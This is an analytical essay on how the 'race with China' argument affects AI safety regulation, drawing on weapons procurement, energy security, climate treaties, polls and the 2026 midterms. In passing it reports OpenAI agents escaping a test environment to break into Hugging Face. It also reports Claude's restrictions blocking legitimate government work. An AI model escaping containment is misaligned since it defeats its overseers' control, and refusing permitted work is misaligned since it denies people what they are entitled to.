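Supporters of the B-1 said that Soviet air defences would soon stop the ageing B-52. Quakers and other religious peace activists led a national campaign against the new bomber, but President Carter had a military reason to cancel it in 1977, because B-52s could launch cruise missiles from outside Soviet defences for less money. The Air Force still wanted the plane, and Reagan attacked the cancellation during his 1980 campaign. He revived the B-1 on the same day he abandoned the MX shelters, and the Air Force bought 100.

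### How the F-22 ended

The F-22 is a good test of the jobs explanation because it had so much political support. In January 2009, 44 senators wrote to President Obama asking him to keep buying it, according to Common Cause's *War Supplemental*. Common Cause also reported that Boeing and Lockheed gave nearly $1.4 million to 50 senators that year and spent nearly $9 million on lobbying. The Senate Armed Services Committee narrowly voted to add $1.75 billion for seven more planes. On 21 July the full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money, WBUR reported in *Senate Sides With Obama, Removes F-22 Money* (2009).

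If companies made the F-22 in 44 states, 88 senators represented some of the workers who built it. At most 40 of those senators voted to keep it and two senators did not vote, so at least 46 voted to end production despite the jobs. Large plants may still have swayed some members. California's two senators, the liberal Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, voted to keep buying F-22s, as The Patriot Post (2009) complained.

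Opposition from the top of the government probably decided the vote. Obama threatened to veto any bill that paid for more than 187 planes. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2009), Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that two presidents and three chairmen of the Joint Chiefs had reached the same judgement. The Air Force's leaders agreed, though Gates had dismissed their predecessors, who wanted more F-22s, in 2008. The official reason was the mishandling of nuclear weapons. Gates expected the alternative, the F-35, to cost less than half as much, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force has solid future capabilities, Secretary Gates says*. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 235* records that 15 Republicans voted to end production. If they had voted the other way, the F-22's supporters would have won by 55 to 43.

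The plane's defenders also appealed to military danger. The Air Force Association's *AFA Rebuttal to Sec Gates' Speech* (2009) pointed out that General John Corley, who ran the Air Force's combat command, thought a fleet of 187 put American strategy at "high risk". Gates replied that by 2020 America would have nearly 1,100 of the most advanced fighters and China would have none.

The forecast proved too optimistic about both countries. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011, and Gates soon told senators that China might have 50 stealth fighters by 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-35 also arrived late, so America had well short of 1,100 advanced fighters in 2020. Gates had won the argument before anyone could check the forecast, and he may still have been right about the larger point, since America kept a big lead. But campaigners who answer the race argument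 by forecasting that the rival will stay far behind may lose credibility if it catches up.

### What the successful campaigns had

| Programme | Local costs | Cheaper alternative | President's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiballistic missile, 1969 | High until the sites moved | Disputed | In favour | Survived on a tied vote |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Sonic boom and airport noise | Ordinary jets | In favour | Cancelled for good |
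| MX shelters, 1981 | Very high | Existing silos | Reagan against | Shelters dropped, 50 missiles built |
| B-1, 1977 | Few | Cruise missiles | Carter against, Reagan in favour | Cancelled, then revived |
| F-22, 2009 | Few | F-35 | Against | Production ended |

Experts disagreed about all five programmes, so disagreement alone cannot explain the different results. Their disagreement gave politicians a respectable reason to oppose a weapon, but usually somebody with power had to want such a reason. Presidents decided to drop the MX shelters and the B-1, and a president's veto threat helped to end the F-22. Congress overruled a president only on the airliner, which had the weakest military claim.

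The alternative also had to satisfy the people who would use it. Air Force leaders accepted the F-35 in place of more F-22s, but the service did not accept cruise missiles in place of the B-1, and it got the bomber under the next president. Five famous cases cannot prove a general rule. The F-22's defeat also did not change how Congress usually bought weapons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Congress Is Poised to Buy More Defense Systems* reported that, within days, members were preparing to approve about $2.75 billion for other programmes that Gates said the Pentagon did not need.

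AI campaigners have some of these advantages. The heads of several leading laboratories have joined the experts who want a slower pace. Mike Rogers and Steve Bannon give the cause some support in the president's party, but Trump opposes a slowdown. For hawks, the equivalent of the F-35 would be another way to stay ahead of China, such as tighter chip controls or better protection for model weights. Campaigners who propose such measures along with a safety rule give hawkish legislators a reason to accept the rule.

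### Data centres and private money

Data centres could give AI companies the local support that aircraft factories give defence contractors. A large one brings construction work and tax revenue, which may matter a great deal to a county with few other industries. But it may need more than a thousand workers to build and only one or two hundred to run, whereas a fighter plant employs people for decades. Neighbours also have to live with its noise and water use, and they fear higher electricity bills. A member of Congress may therefore lose votes by welcoming a data centre, which is seldom true of a missile factory.

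Campaigners can use these grievances, but the MX shows their limits. Residents of Utah objected to the shelters, and the government moved the missiles to Wyoming. If a county rejects a data centre, the developer may likewise build it in another county or abroad, without making any model safer.

Most of the money in AI is also private. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These agreements total at most $800 million, or about 0.12% of the $650 billion that four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026. AI companies therefore depend much less on the Pentagon than Lockheed does. In 2026 one of them refused the Pentagon's terms.

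### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for military customers barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted those limits at first and gave the company a Top Secret clearance. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

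On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would declare it a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, accused it of "betrayal" and promised the armed forces a "more patriotic service". This came close to the disloyalty charge, although he did not say Anthropic was helping China. Axios noted in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that his order, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs.

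Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that never raised such concerns. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The limits thus put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its American competitors. A law binding all of them would have prevented this.

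Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she did not accept that it really feared sabotage. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. Agencies also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

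In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law, a 2018 statute that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter because the company could shape how each new version of Claude behaved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

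The Pentagon had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from doing their work more than once, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), though Judge Lin described one such case as a problem with the commercial version that Anthropic worked to fix. The claim that the company was a danger to national security is much less convincing, since officials were seeking its help with Mythos at the same time. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit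 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to it.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers are private, but that did not fully protect it. Its October share filing listed the dispute among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other companies that sell to the government may conclude that setting their own safety limits is risky. A different administration could instead use its buying power to demand outside testing, but government sales bring in so little of the industry's revenue that some companies might stop selling to it.

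## Energy security and the climate movement after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Oil and gas companies can appeal to national security more easily than AI developers, because voters feel a fuel shortage within weeks. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of its mostly rich member countries, defines energy security in *Emergency response and energy security* as the uninterrupted availability of energy at an affordable price. That means coping with a sudden loss of supply in the short term and investing in enough new supply in the long term.

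Russia provided 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, people made two claims in the name of energy security. One was that Europe and its allies immediately needed more oil, gas and coal from anywhere but Russia. The other was that Europe needed to depend less on imported fuel. A government could accept both for a while, since nobody can build enough wind farms before the next winter. But the two claims conflict over long-term commitments, because a gas terminal or a 20-year gas contract outlasts the emergency.

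### The case for more fuel

While war was still only a threat, the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil and gas lobby, was arguing on social media for more exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to the campaign group Oil Change International. On the day of the invasion, its president, Mike Sommers, criticised "policies that restrict U.S. natural gas and oil development", Fortune (2022) reported. He then wrote to the interior secretary that American energy was a "strategic asset" and warned her against delays. The White House replied that companies were not fully using the permits they already had, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Oil Industry Stirs Blowback After Weaving War Into U.S. Lobbying*.

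The climate think tank InfluenceMap studied the month after the invasion and concluded in *The US Oil/Gas Industry and the War in Ukraine* that the industry was using the war to promote "long-standing policy asks". That is probably right, but an old request can become more reasonable when circumstances change. Europe did need replacement gas, and American companies later supplied much of it. Sommers (2022) pointed out that in an IEA scenario where every country met its climate goals, oil and gas would still provide nearly half the world's energy in 2040. His case for new drilling rights was weaker, because a new field usually takes years to produce anything.

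European governments acted on the same claim. Germany had no LNG terminal before the war. It planned to have six floating terminals by the end of 2023, with capacity for 32 billion cubic metres a year, according to OSW (2022), a Polish research institute. It also passed a law that let coal plants return from the reserve. The Mehrum plant was allowed to run only until 31 March 2024, according to SMARD, the German regulator's data site.

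Britain backed both renewables and fossil fuels. In its April 2022 energy strategy, the government raised the 2030 target for offshore wind from 40 gigawatts to 50 and promised new North Sea oil and gas licences. Liz Truss's government lifted a ban on fracking in England that September, and Rishi Sunak restored it the next month.

### What was temporary and what lasted

| Measure | Intended life | What happened |
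|---|---|---|
| German coal plants back from reserve | Until March 2024 | Left the market on schedule |
| EU target of using 15% less gas | Emergency rule | Demand fell 18% in the first winter, then rose in 2024 and 2025 |
| Gas contracts with Qatar | 27 years | Due to run until about 2053 |
| Ban on Russian gas | Permanent | Due to cover LNG from the end of 2026 and pipeline gas from autumn 2027 |
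| New wind and solar plants | 25 years or more | Wind and solar overtook fossil fuels in EU electricity in 2025 |

The return to coal was as brief as the German government had promised. Five STEAG plants with a combined capacity of 2.5 gigawatts left the market on 1 April 2024, although they stayed available as an emergency reserve, according to Mining Report's *News in Brief 03_2024* (2024). Climate campaigners still had reason to be angry about a deal made in October 2022. The energy company RWE agreed to stop burning coal in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years early, in exchange for permission to run two units for longer and dig up the coal under Lützerath, an abandoned hamlet. Thousands of people protested there in January 2023, and the police cleared them out.

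The gas deals will last much longer. In October 2023 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni each agreed to buy Qatari gas for 27 years from 2026, past the EU's 2050 deadline for climate neutrality. Murray's *EU gas demand set to drop seven per cent by 2030* reports a later study in which the energy think tank Ember warned that falling demand could leave new gas plants and infrastructure stranded. An idle terminal wastes money but has little effect on emissions, so the danger for the climate is that its owners lobby to keep it in use.

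### Setback or acceleration

The case that the invasion sped up the move to clean energy rests largely on REPowerEU, the plan the EU launched in May 2022 to end its dependence on Russian fuel by saving energy, buying gas elsewhere and building renewables faster. According to the Council of the EU, the plan received an estimated €65.3 billion of investment through national plans, and Russia's share of gas imports fell to 19% in 2024. Europalov's *EUs energiunion* reported that the share was 12% by August 2025. Europe also used 138 billion cubic metres less gas between August 2022 and May 2024, according to EUbusiness, though a mild winter helped and some factories saved gas only by producing less.

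Electricity changed the most. Coal supplied about 16% of the EU's power in 2022, slightly more than the year before, and then fell to a record low of 9.2% in 2025. That year wind and solar produced 30%, up from 20% five years earlier, and all fossil fuels produced 29%, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Europeans installed 65.1 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2021, though installations dipped from the previous year for the first time since 2016, according to the trade publication TaiyangNews.

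Some of this would have happened without the war. The European Commission had already proposed in 2021 that renewables should supply 40% of the EU's energy by 2030. After the invasion it raised its proposal to 45%, and the final law, passed in 2023, set the target at 42.5%. That is 2.5 points above the pre-war proposal, but the war may have added more than that, because governments often weaken the Commission's proposals.

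People who see a setback can point to gas. EU demand rose 2% in 2025, to 340 bcm, and *EU needs more than one solution to decarbonise its gas market* (2026), by the EU energy regulator ACER, warned that further reductions "are not guaranteed". LNG imports rose 29% in 2025, according to oEnergetice's *EU gas consumption rises for second year*. The United States supplied 76 bcm, or 57.9% of the EU's LNG, according to Rigzone's *LNG Made Up 45 Percent of EU Gas Imports in 2025* (2026). That is about 26% of all EU gas imports, well below Russia's old share but still a heavy reliance on one country. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by only about 0.8% in 2025, after falling 2.1% in 2024. CREA's *EU fossil fuel imports and CO2 emissions in 2025* attributes the smaller fall to the weather, as cold raised heating demand while wind and hydropower produced less.

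Governments strengthened some climate policies and weakened others. The US Congress passed its largest climate law in August 2022, six months into the war, but in 2025 it cut back much of the law's support for wind and solar. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to cut emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040, but they allowed foreign carbon credits to count towards the target and delayed a carbon price on heating and road fuel. In Britain, the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. That was the main demand of Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads, which ended its street protests in 2025. By then, British courts had sentenced several of its members to years in prison under tougher protest laws.

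Europe's climate movement lost some political ground even as the energy system changed in the direction it wanted. Most of these losses came in 2024 and 2025, when gas was far cheaper than at its 2022 peak. Farmers' protests, election results and worries about industrial costs therefore probably explain more of them than the appeal to energy security does, although the energy crisis had helped to create the worries about costs.

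### The Strait of Hormuz

War with Iran tested both sides again in 2026. By mid-April, fewer than 15 tankers a day were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, down from 140 before the war, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Energy shock 2.0*. Damage to Qatar's plants removed 17% of its LNG export capacity for three to five years, just as the 27-year contracts were due to begin.

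Countries returned to coal again, mainly in Asia. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecast that expensive gas and an unusually strong El Niño would raise world coal use by 1.2%. The agency had earlier forecast a fall. Japan temporarily relaxed its limits on inefficient coal plants, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *IEA’s Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). South Korea's coal-fired generation rose by 30% in the first quarter, but most of that quarter preceded the war, and the country's nuclear output was also low. EU coal use kept falling, but less steeply than the IEA had expected. The agency expected the EU's emissions from electricity to fall by 5% in 2026, according to the Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war* (2026).

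International Business Times' *US Oil Companies Are Coming Out as Victors of the Iran War* (2026) reported that American oil companies had made more than $130 billion since the war began. Executives mostly kept to their existing investment plans instead of rushing to increase production, perhaps because they doubted that high prices would last. Their caution suggests that regulation was not the main thing holding production back.

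European officials were quicker than in 2022 to treat the crisis as a reason to use less fuel. The European Commission's *AccelerateEU* (2026), published that April, called clean energy a "security imperative" and put the EU's extra spending on fossil fuel imports at €24 billion over 52 days. Governments may also ask to exceed EU spending limits by up to 0.3% of GDP a year, but only to reduce their dependence on fossil fuels, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The EU must make the Hormuz crisis a turning point*. Changing suppliers had protected Europe from Russian blackmail, but it was still exposed to a war in the Gulf. Although Qatar had supplied only about 8% of the EU's LNG in 2025, gas prices rose across Europe because buyers everywhere compete for the same cargoes.

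World emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by about 0.4% in 2026, largely because of the oil shock, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now cancels about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, which is too little for a lasting decline.

### The Senate votes 95–0

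Europeans did not have to ask in either crisis whether China would save gas too. American senators asked a similar question about the climate in 1997, and their answer is climate policy's closest parallel to the unilateral-handicap objection.

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any climate treaty that would cause "serious harm" to the US economy. It also opposed new limits on developed countries' emissions unless the treaty set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. Those commitments had to "limit or reduce" emissions, so a promise to slow their growth might have been enough. The Congressional Record's *S. Res. 98* (1997) lists China, Mexico, India,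 Brazil and South Korea among the developing countries.

Negotiators could hardly satisfy the Senate, because every government in the talks had agreed in 1995 that developing countries would make no new commitments in that round. The National Center for Public Policy Research, which opposed the treaty, pointed this out during the final conference in its *Kyoto Daily Bulletin #3* (1997).

Byrd accepted that climate change was a threat. He objected, in testimony printed in the Congressional Record, that the treaty could hurt American industry and still fail to deal with the problem. He made no claim about military power, so this was not the full race argument. Another senator said that the treaty left out the countries that would become the largest emitters. He was right about China, which overtook the United States within about ten years. American cuts would still have lowered the world total,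 much as one careful AI developer in the earlier worked example would remove its own share of the danger, but America would have paid the whole cost of its cuts and received only part of the benefit.

President Clinton pledged that October to accept no binding obligations unless key developing nations took part, according to a resolution of the Illinois General Assembly. His administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators, including Hagel, saying it exempted countries such as China and India and would seriously harm the American economy, the same two objections as in the Senate resolution.

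The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* overstates the effect of a nonbinding resolution when it says that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the treaty violated the resolution. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes, and the resolution mainly showed that Kyoto would not get them. The Senate was also less hostile to climate policy than the 95 votes for the resolution suggest, since John Kerry and other supporters of a treaty voted for the resolution too.

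### What AI safety can offer a hawk

Supporters of clean energy had an answer to Byrd that did not depend on China. A wind farm in Spain replaces imported gas whatever China burns, so Spain becomes more secure even if no other country acts. Advocates told defence ministers that clean energy made their countries safer. Ember's *The energy security fallout* (2026) appeared within weeks of the closure of the strait.

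The security case for clean energy has limits. It also supports any domestic fuel, including German lignite, the dirtiest kind of coal. It is much weaker in the United States, which exports more energy than it imports and can call its own gas secure. China makes most of the world's solar panels, so Europe could exchange one dependence for another. However, installed panels would keep working if China stopped selling them, while gas boilers need a constant supply of gas.

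AI safety advocates have a few products of this kind. The clearest is security for model weights, which protects them from Chinese spies and from terrorists who would remove a model's safeguards, whether or not China protects its own. Tests for hacking and weapons skills show the government what an enemy could do with a model. Research that makes AI agents obey their instructions should also appeal to generals, who don't want weapons that escape their control the way OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

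But wind power replaces gas, whereas securing a model's weights doesn't replace the need for a more capable model and may make a government feel safer about racing. Hawks can therefore accept the whole security programme and still oppose a slowdown. They may even use security to justify secrecy that keeps independent testers out.

A short slowdown can still make sense on security grounds if, as Parrack suggested, companies use the time to protect their models. Suppose America leads by eight months, there is a 40% chance that China will steal the leading model, and a theft would erase the lead. The expected lead is then 4.8 months. A two-month delay would cut the lead to six months if China kept going at full speed. But if better security reduced the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead would rise to 5.4 months, so a hawk should prefer the delay. If the chance of theft stayed above 20%,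 the delay would shrink the expected lead. Companies might also be able to improve security without slowing down, in which case a hawk would not want the delay.

This reasoning cannot justify a year's halt that China ignores, which would use up the whole lead even if nobody stole anything.

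## Whether the argument moves voters and legislators

Voters cannot see for themselves whether China is catching up in AI. Most Americans still choose safety when pollsters ask them to weigh it against speed, but these polls only record what people think at the time. To measure whether and how much the race argument changes opinion, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

### Safety or speed

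In 2025 Gallup asked American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want this result, since Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen America in its competition with China.

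Gallup's question did not mention China, but a Fox News poll that December did. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* had asked about "competitiveness" in March 2025.

| Survey | Safety option | Speed option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Maintain rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure |
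| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises | 62% to 20% |

Fox named China in its question and found twice as much support for speed as Gallup, but about the same support for caution. Fox offered two answers, and almost nobody was undecided, so some people who would have told Gallup they were unsure may have picked a side. The word "strict" may matter more than the word "China", since support for safety was 18 points lower when the question asked about strict rules rather than about maintaining rules. But the polls used different samples in different months. To isolate the effect of one word, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half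 of the same sample.

Change Research asked about this choice more directly in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might cede its lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's polling a year earlier, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, so they evidently want both safety and the lead.

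None of these questions specified how long the delay would be or how likely China was to take the lead. Someone who would accept a month's delay for testing might reject a year's halt, so the polls are stronger evidence of public support for testing than for a halt.

Pollsters get a more hawkish answer when they ask about leadership alone. In Gallup's survey, 79% called it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, offered more levels of importance. In that survey, 43% thought American leadership was extremely or very important, and another 34% thought it was somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to Gallup's figure, but a politician who quotes the 79% gives a very different impression from one who quotes the 43%.

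A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults to rate several goals for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which they would choose if the two conflicted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

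### Experiments with messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults several years before ChatGPT and included an experiment on the idea of an arms race with China. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, such a race was beginning. Some people then also read one of three short news articles:

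- A security official said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed for AI to serve all of humanity.

Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The second was that America should cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

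The article about staying ahead did little to change either answer. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but none of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation. The Musk result may be due to chance, because Hawking's similar warning had little effect and testing three articles on two statements makes six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.

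The hawkish article may have failed because even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore tested the effect of an extra argument for racing, not the effect of learning about the race. Many respondents also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Answers to the statements about each were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Only the readers of Musk's warning tended to treat arming and cooperating as alternatives.

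*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent experiment, asked people in seven countries to judge regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, including whether the rules were national or international. Because the experiment varied the rules and not the arguments for them, it can show which rules people prefer but not whether a warning about China changes their minds. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This suggests that the desire for rules isn't limited to the West, though Chinese public opinion has limited influence on Beijing.

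Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 experiment did not measure support for domestic regulation, so neither side can cite it as proof that the race argument works or fails against a safety rule. To test this, researchers could describe a specific rule, such as a 30-day test before release, and show the race argument to a random half of the sample. Another group could read the argument together with a reply. Everyone could answer again a month later, since people often forget a message quickly.

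### Officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and by 25 points to 68% among Republicans. Officials' views can evidently shift quickly towards regulation, although the surveys are not proof that ChatGPT caused the change.

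About a quarter of these officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a great-power war, the subjects on which the race argument depends. These were among the highest rates of "don't know" answers in the survey. 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they would presumably have to rely on other people's judgement about China. Members of Congress have staff and briefings on national security, so the results may not apply to them.

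Researchers studying Congress mostly have to rely on what members say and how they vote. The study of Senate hearings described earlier could not show whether industry witnesses had persuaded senators or senators had persuaded them. Abiri concludes that the story of an arms race limits what American regulators attempt and reduces international efforts to toothless statements of principle, but this conclusion interprets the record and does not measure influence. Senators who talk about beating China do not always vote against regulation. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

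Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI issues, using votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, regulation and national security, and differed widely only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These scores give campaigners little reason to assume that a Republican will accept the race argument or that a Democrat will reject it, though averages can hide strong disagreements within a party.

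The best evidence about any single official is still Trump's explanation for postponing the order on AI testing, but it doesn't show how many legislators would have reasoned the same way.

### The money in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, flipping more than 40 House seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the industry's political power spent $44.4 million. Brad Carson, the founder of Public First, the main pro-safety network, had expected to be outspent. He told NOTUS he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public sentiment than $100 million and 15%.

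The pro-safety side also received industry money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. The count may also understate spending by Leading the Future, the main industry network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

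The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York race that Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's AI safety bill, lost. His defeat was the industry's clearest success. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, with two still to vote. But all of Public First's candidates except Bores had also won. Both sides could build such records by backing likely winners. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that most of the races in which AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money were for safe seats.

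In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the largest was in South Carolina. Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham there after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements about the cost of living.

Public First's results suggest that a candidate's party mattered more than support for AI safety. Gage lists four Democrats the group supported in competitive or closely watched races, and all four won, including Scott Wiener, who had introduced California's SB 1047. Only one of the five Republicans on the list won. Two other groups, both hostile to the industry's political money, campaigned against a total of ten candidates. All ten lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The Democratic wave does not explain the defeat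 of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who was also among the ten.

Newsweek noted that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that they lost their seats because of their views on AI. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the defeated ones would be too.

### Did voters care about AI?

Polls disagreed widely on how much AI influenced voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew its headline from exit polling of this kind. But Brent Buchanan's Republican polling firm, Cygnal, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

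Both numbers can be accurate, because a voter can call AI, prices, health care and corruption all major factors and still name prices as the main one. The 56% shows that many people had AI in mind, but the 1% is a better guide to how many would switch parties over it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

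Those local measures gave voters a more direct choice. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Some voters may have opposed data centres knowing that the president considered them essential for beating China. But someone can oppose a data centre nearby and still want America to build one elsewhere. The measures were also about electricity, water and land, so they did not test whether voters would accept a Chinese lead for the sake of safety.

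### Why officials can cite China anyway

The gap between the public and Republican officials narrows when those officials are compared with their own supporters. In Pew Research Center's survey, 54% of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. A Republican who depends on older voters may be representing them fairly when he talks about China, even if most of them would also like safety rules.

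When an issue has low salience, a legislator can safely ignore a view that 80% of people hold, because almost none of them will change their vote over it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither party had an obvious electoral incentive to act. Congress likewise kept funding missiles despite the popularity of the nuclear freeze.

Companies and investors with billions at stake follow the debate much more closely than voters do. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sought military contracts, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Such an advertisement needs to reach only a few hundred people in Washington.

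Officials may also know things that the public doesn't. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought America was, whereas tests of the leading models put America ahead. It isn't clear how learning this would change opinion, since some people might worry less about China and support a slowdown, while others might want to protect America's lead. Zhang and Dafoe recommended in 2019 that researchers test how opinion changes when people are given accurate information about the two countries. Secret intelligence could also give officials a better reason to worry, but voters can't evaluate it.

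The new Congress will test these explanations. In the essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) already treats the election as a mandate for regulation. Hashim expects the defeats of the industry's super PACs to make members of Congress less afraid of them. If the China argument worked because of that fear, more Republicans should support safety rules in 2027. If they keep opposing the same rules on the same grounds, they probably either believe the argument or are following a president who does.

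## AI safety measures that passed despite the China objection

Between 2024 and 2026 several legislatures regulated frontier AI developers despite the China objection, and the US Senate refused to stop states from doing so. A success here is either a measure that became law even though opponents raised the China objection, or a proposed ban on regulation that failed even though its supporters cited China.

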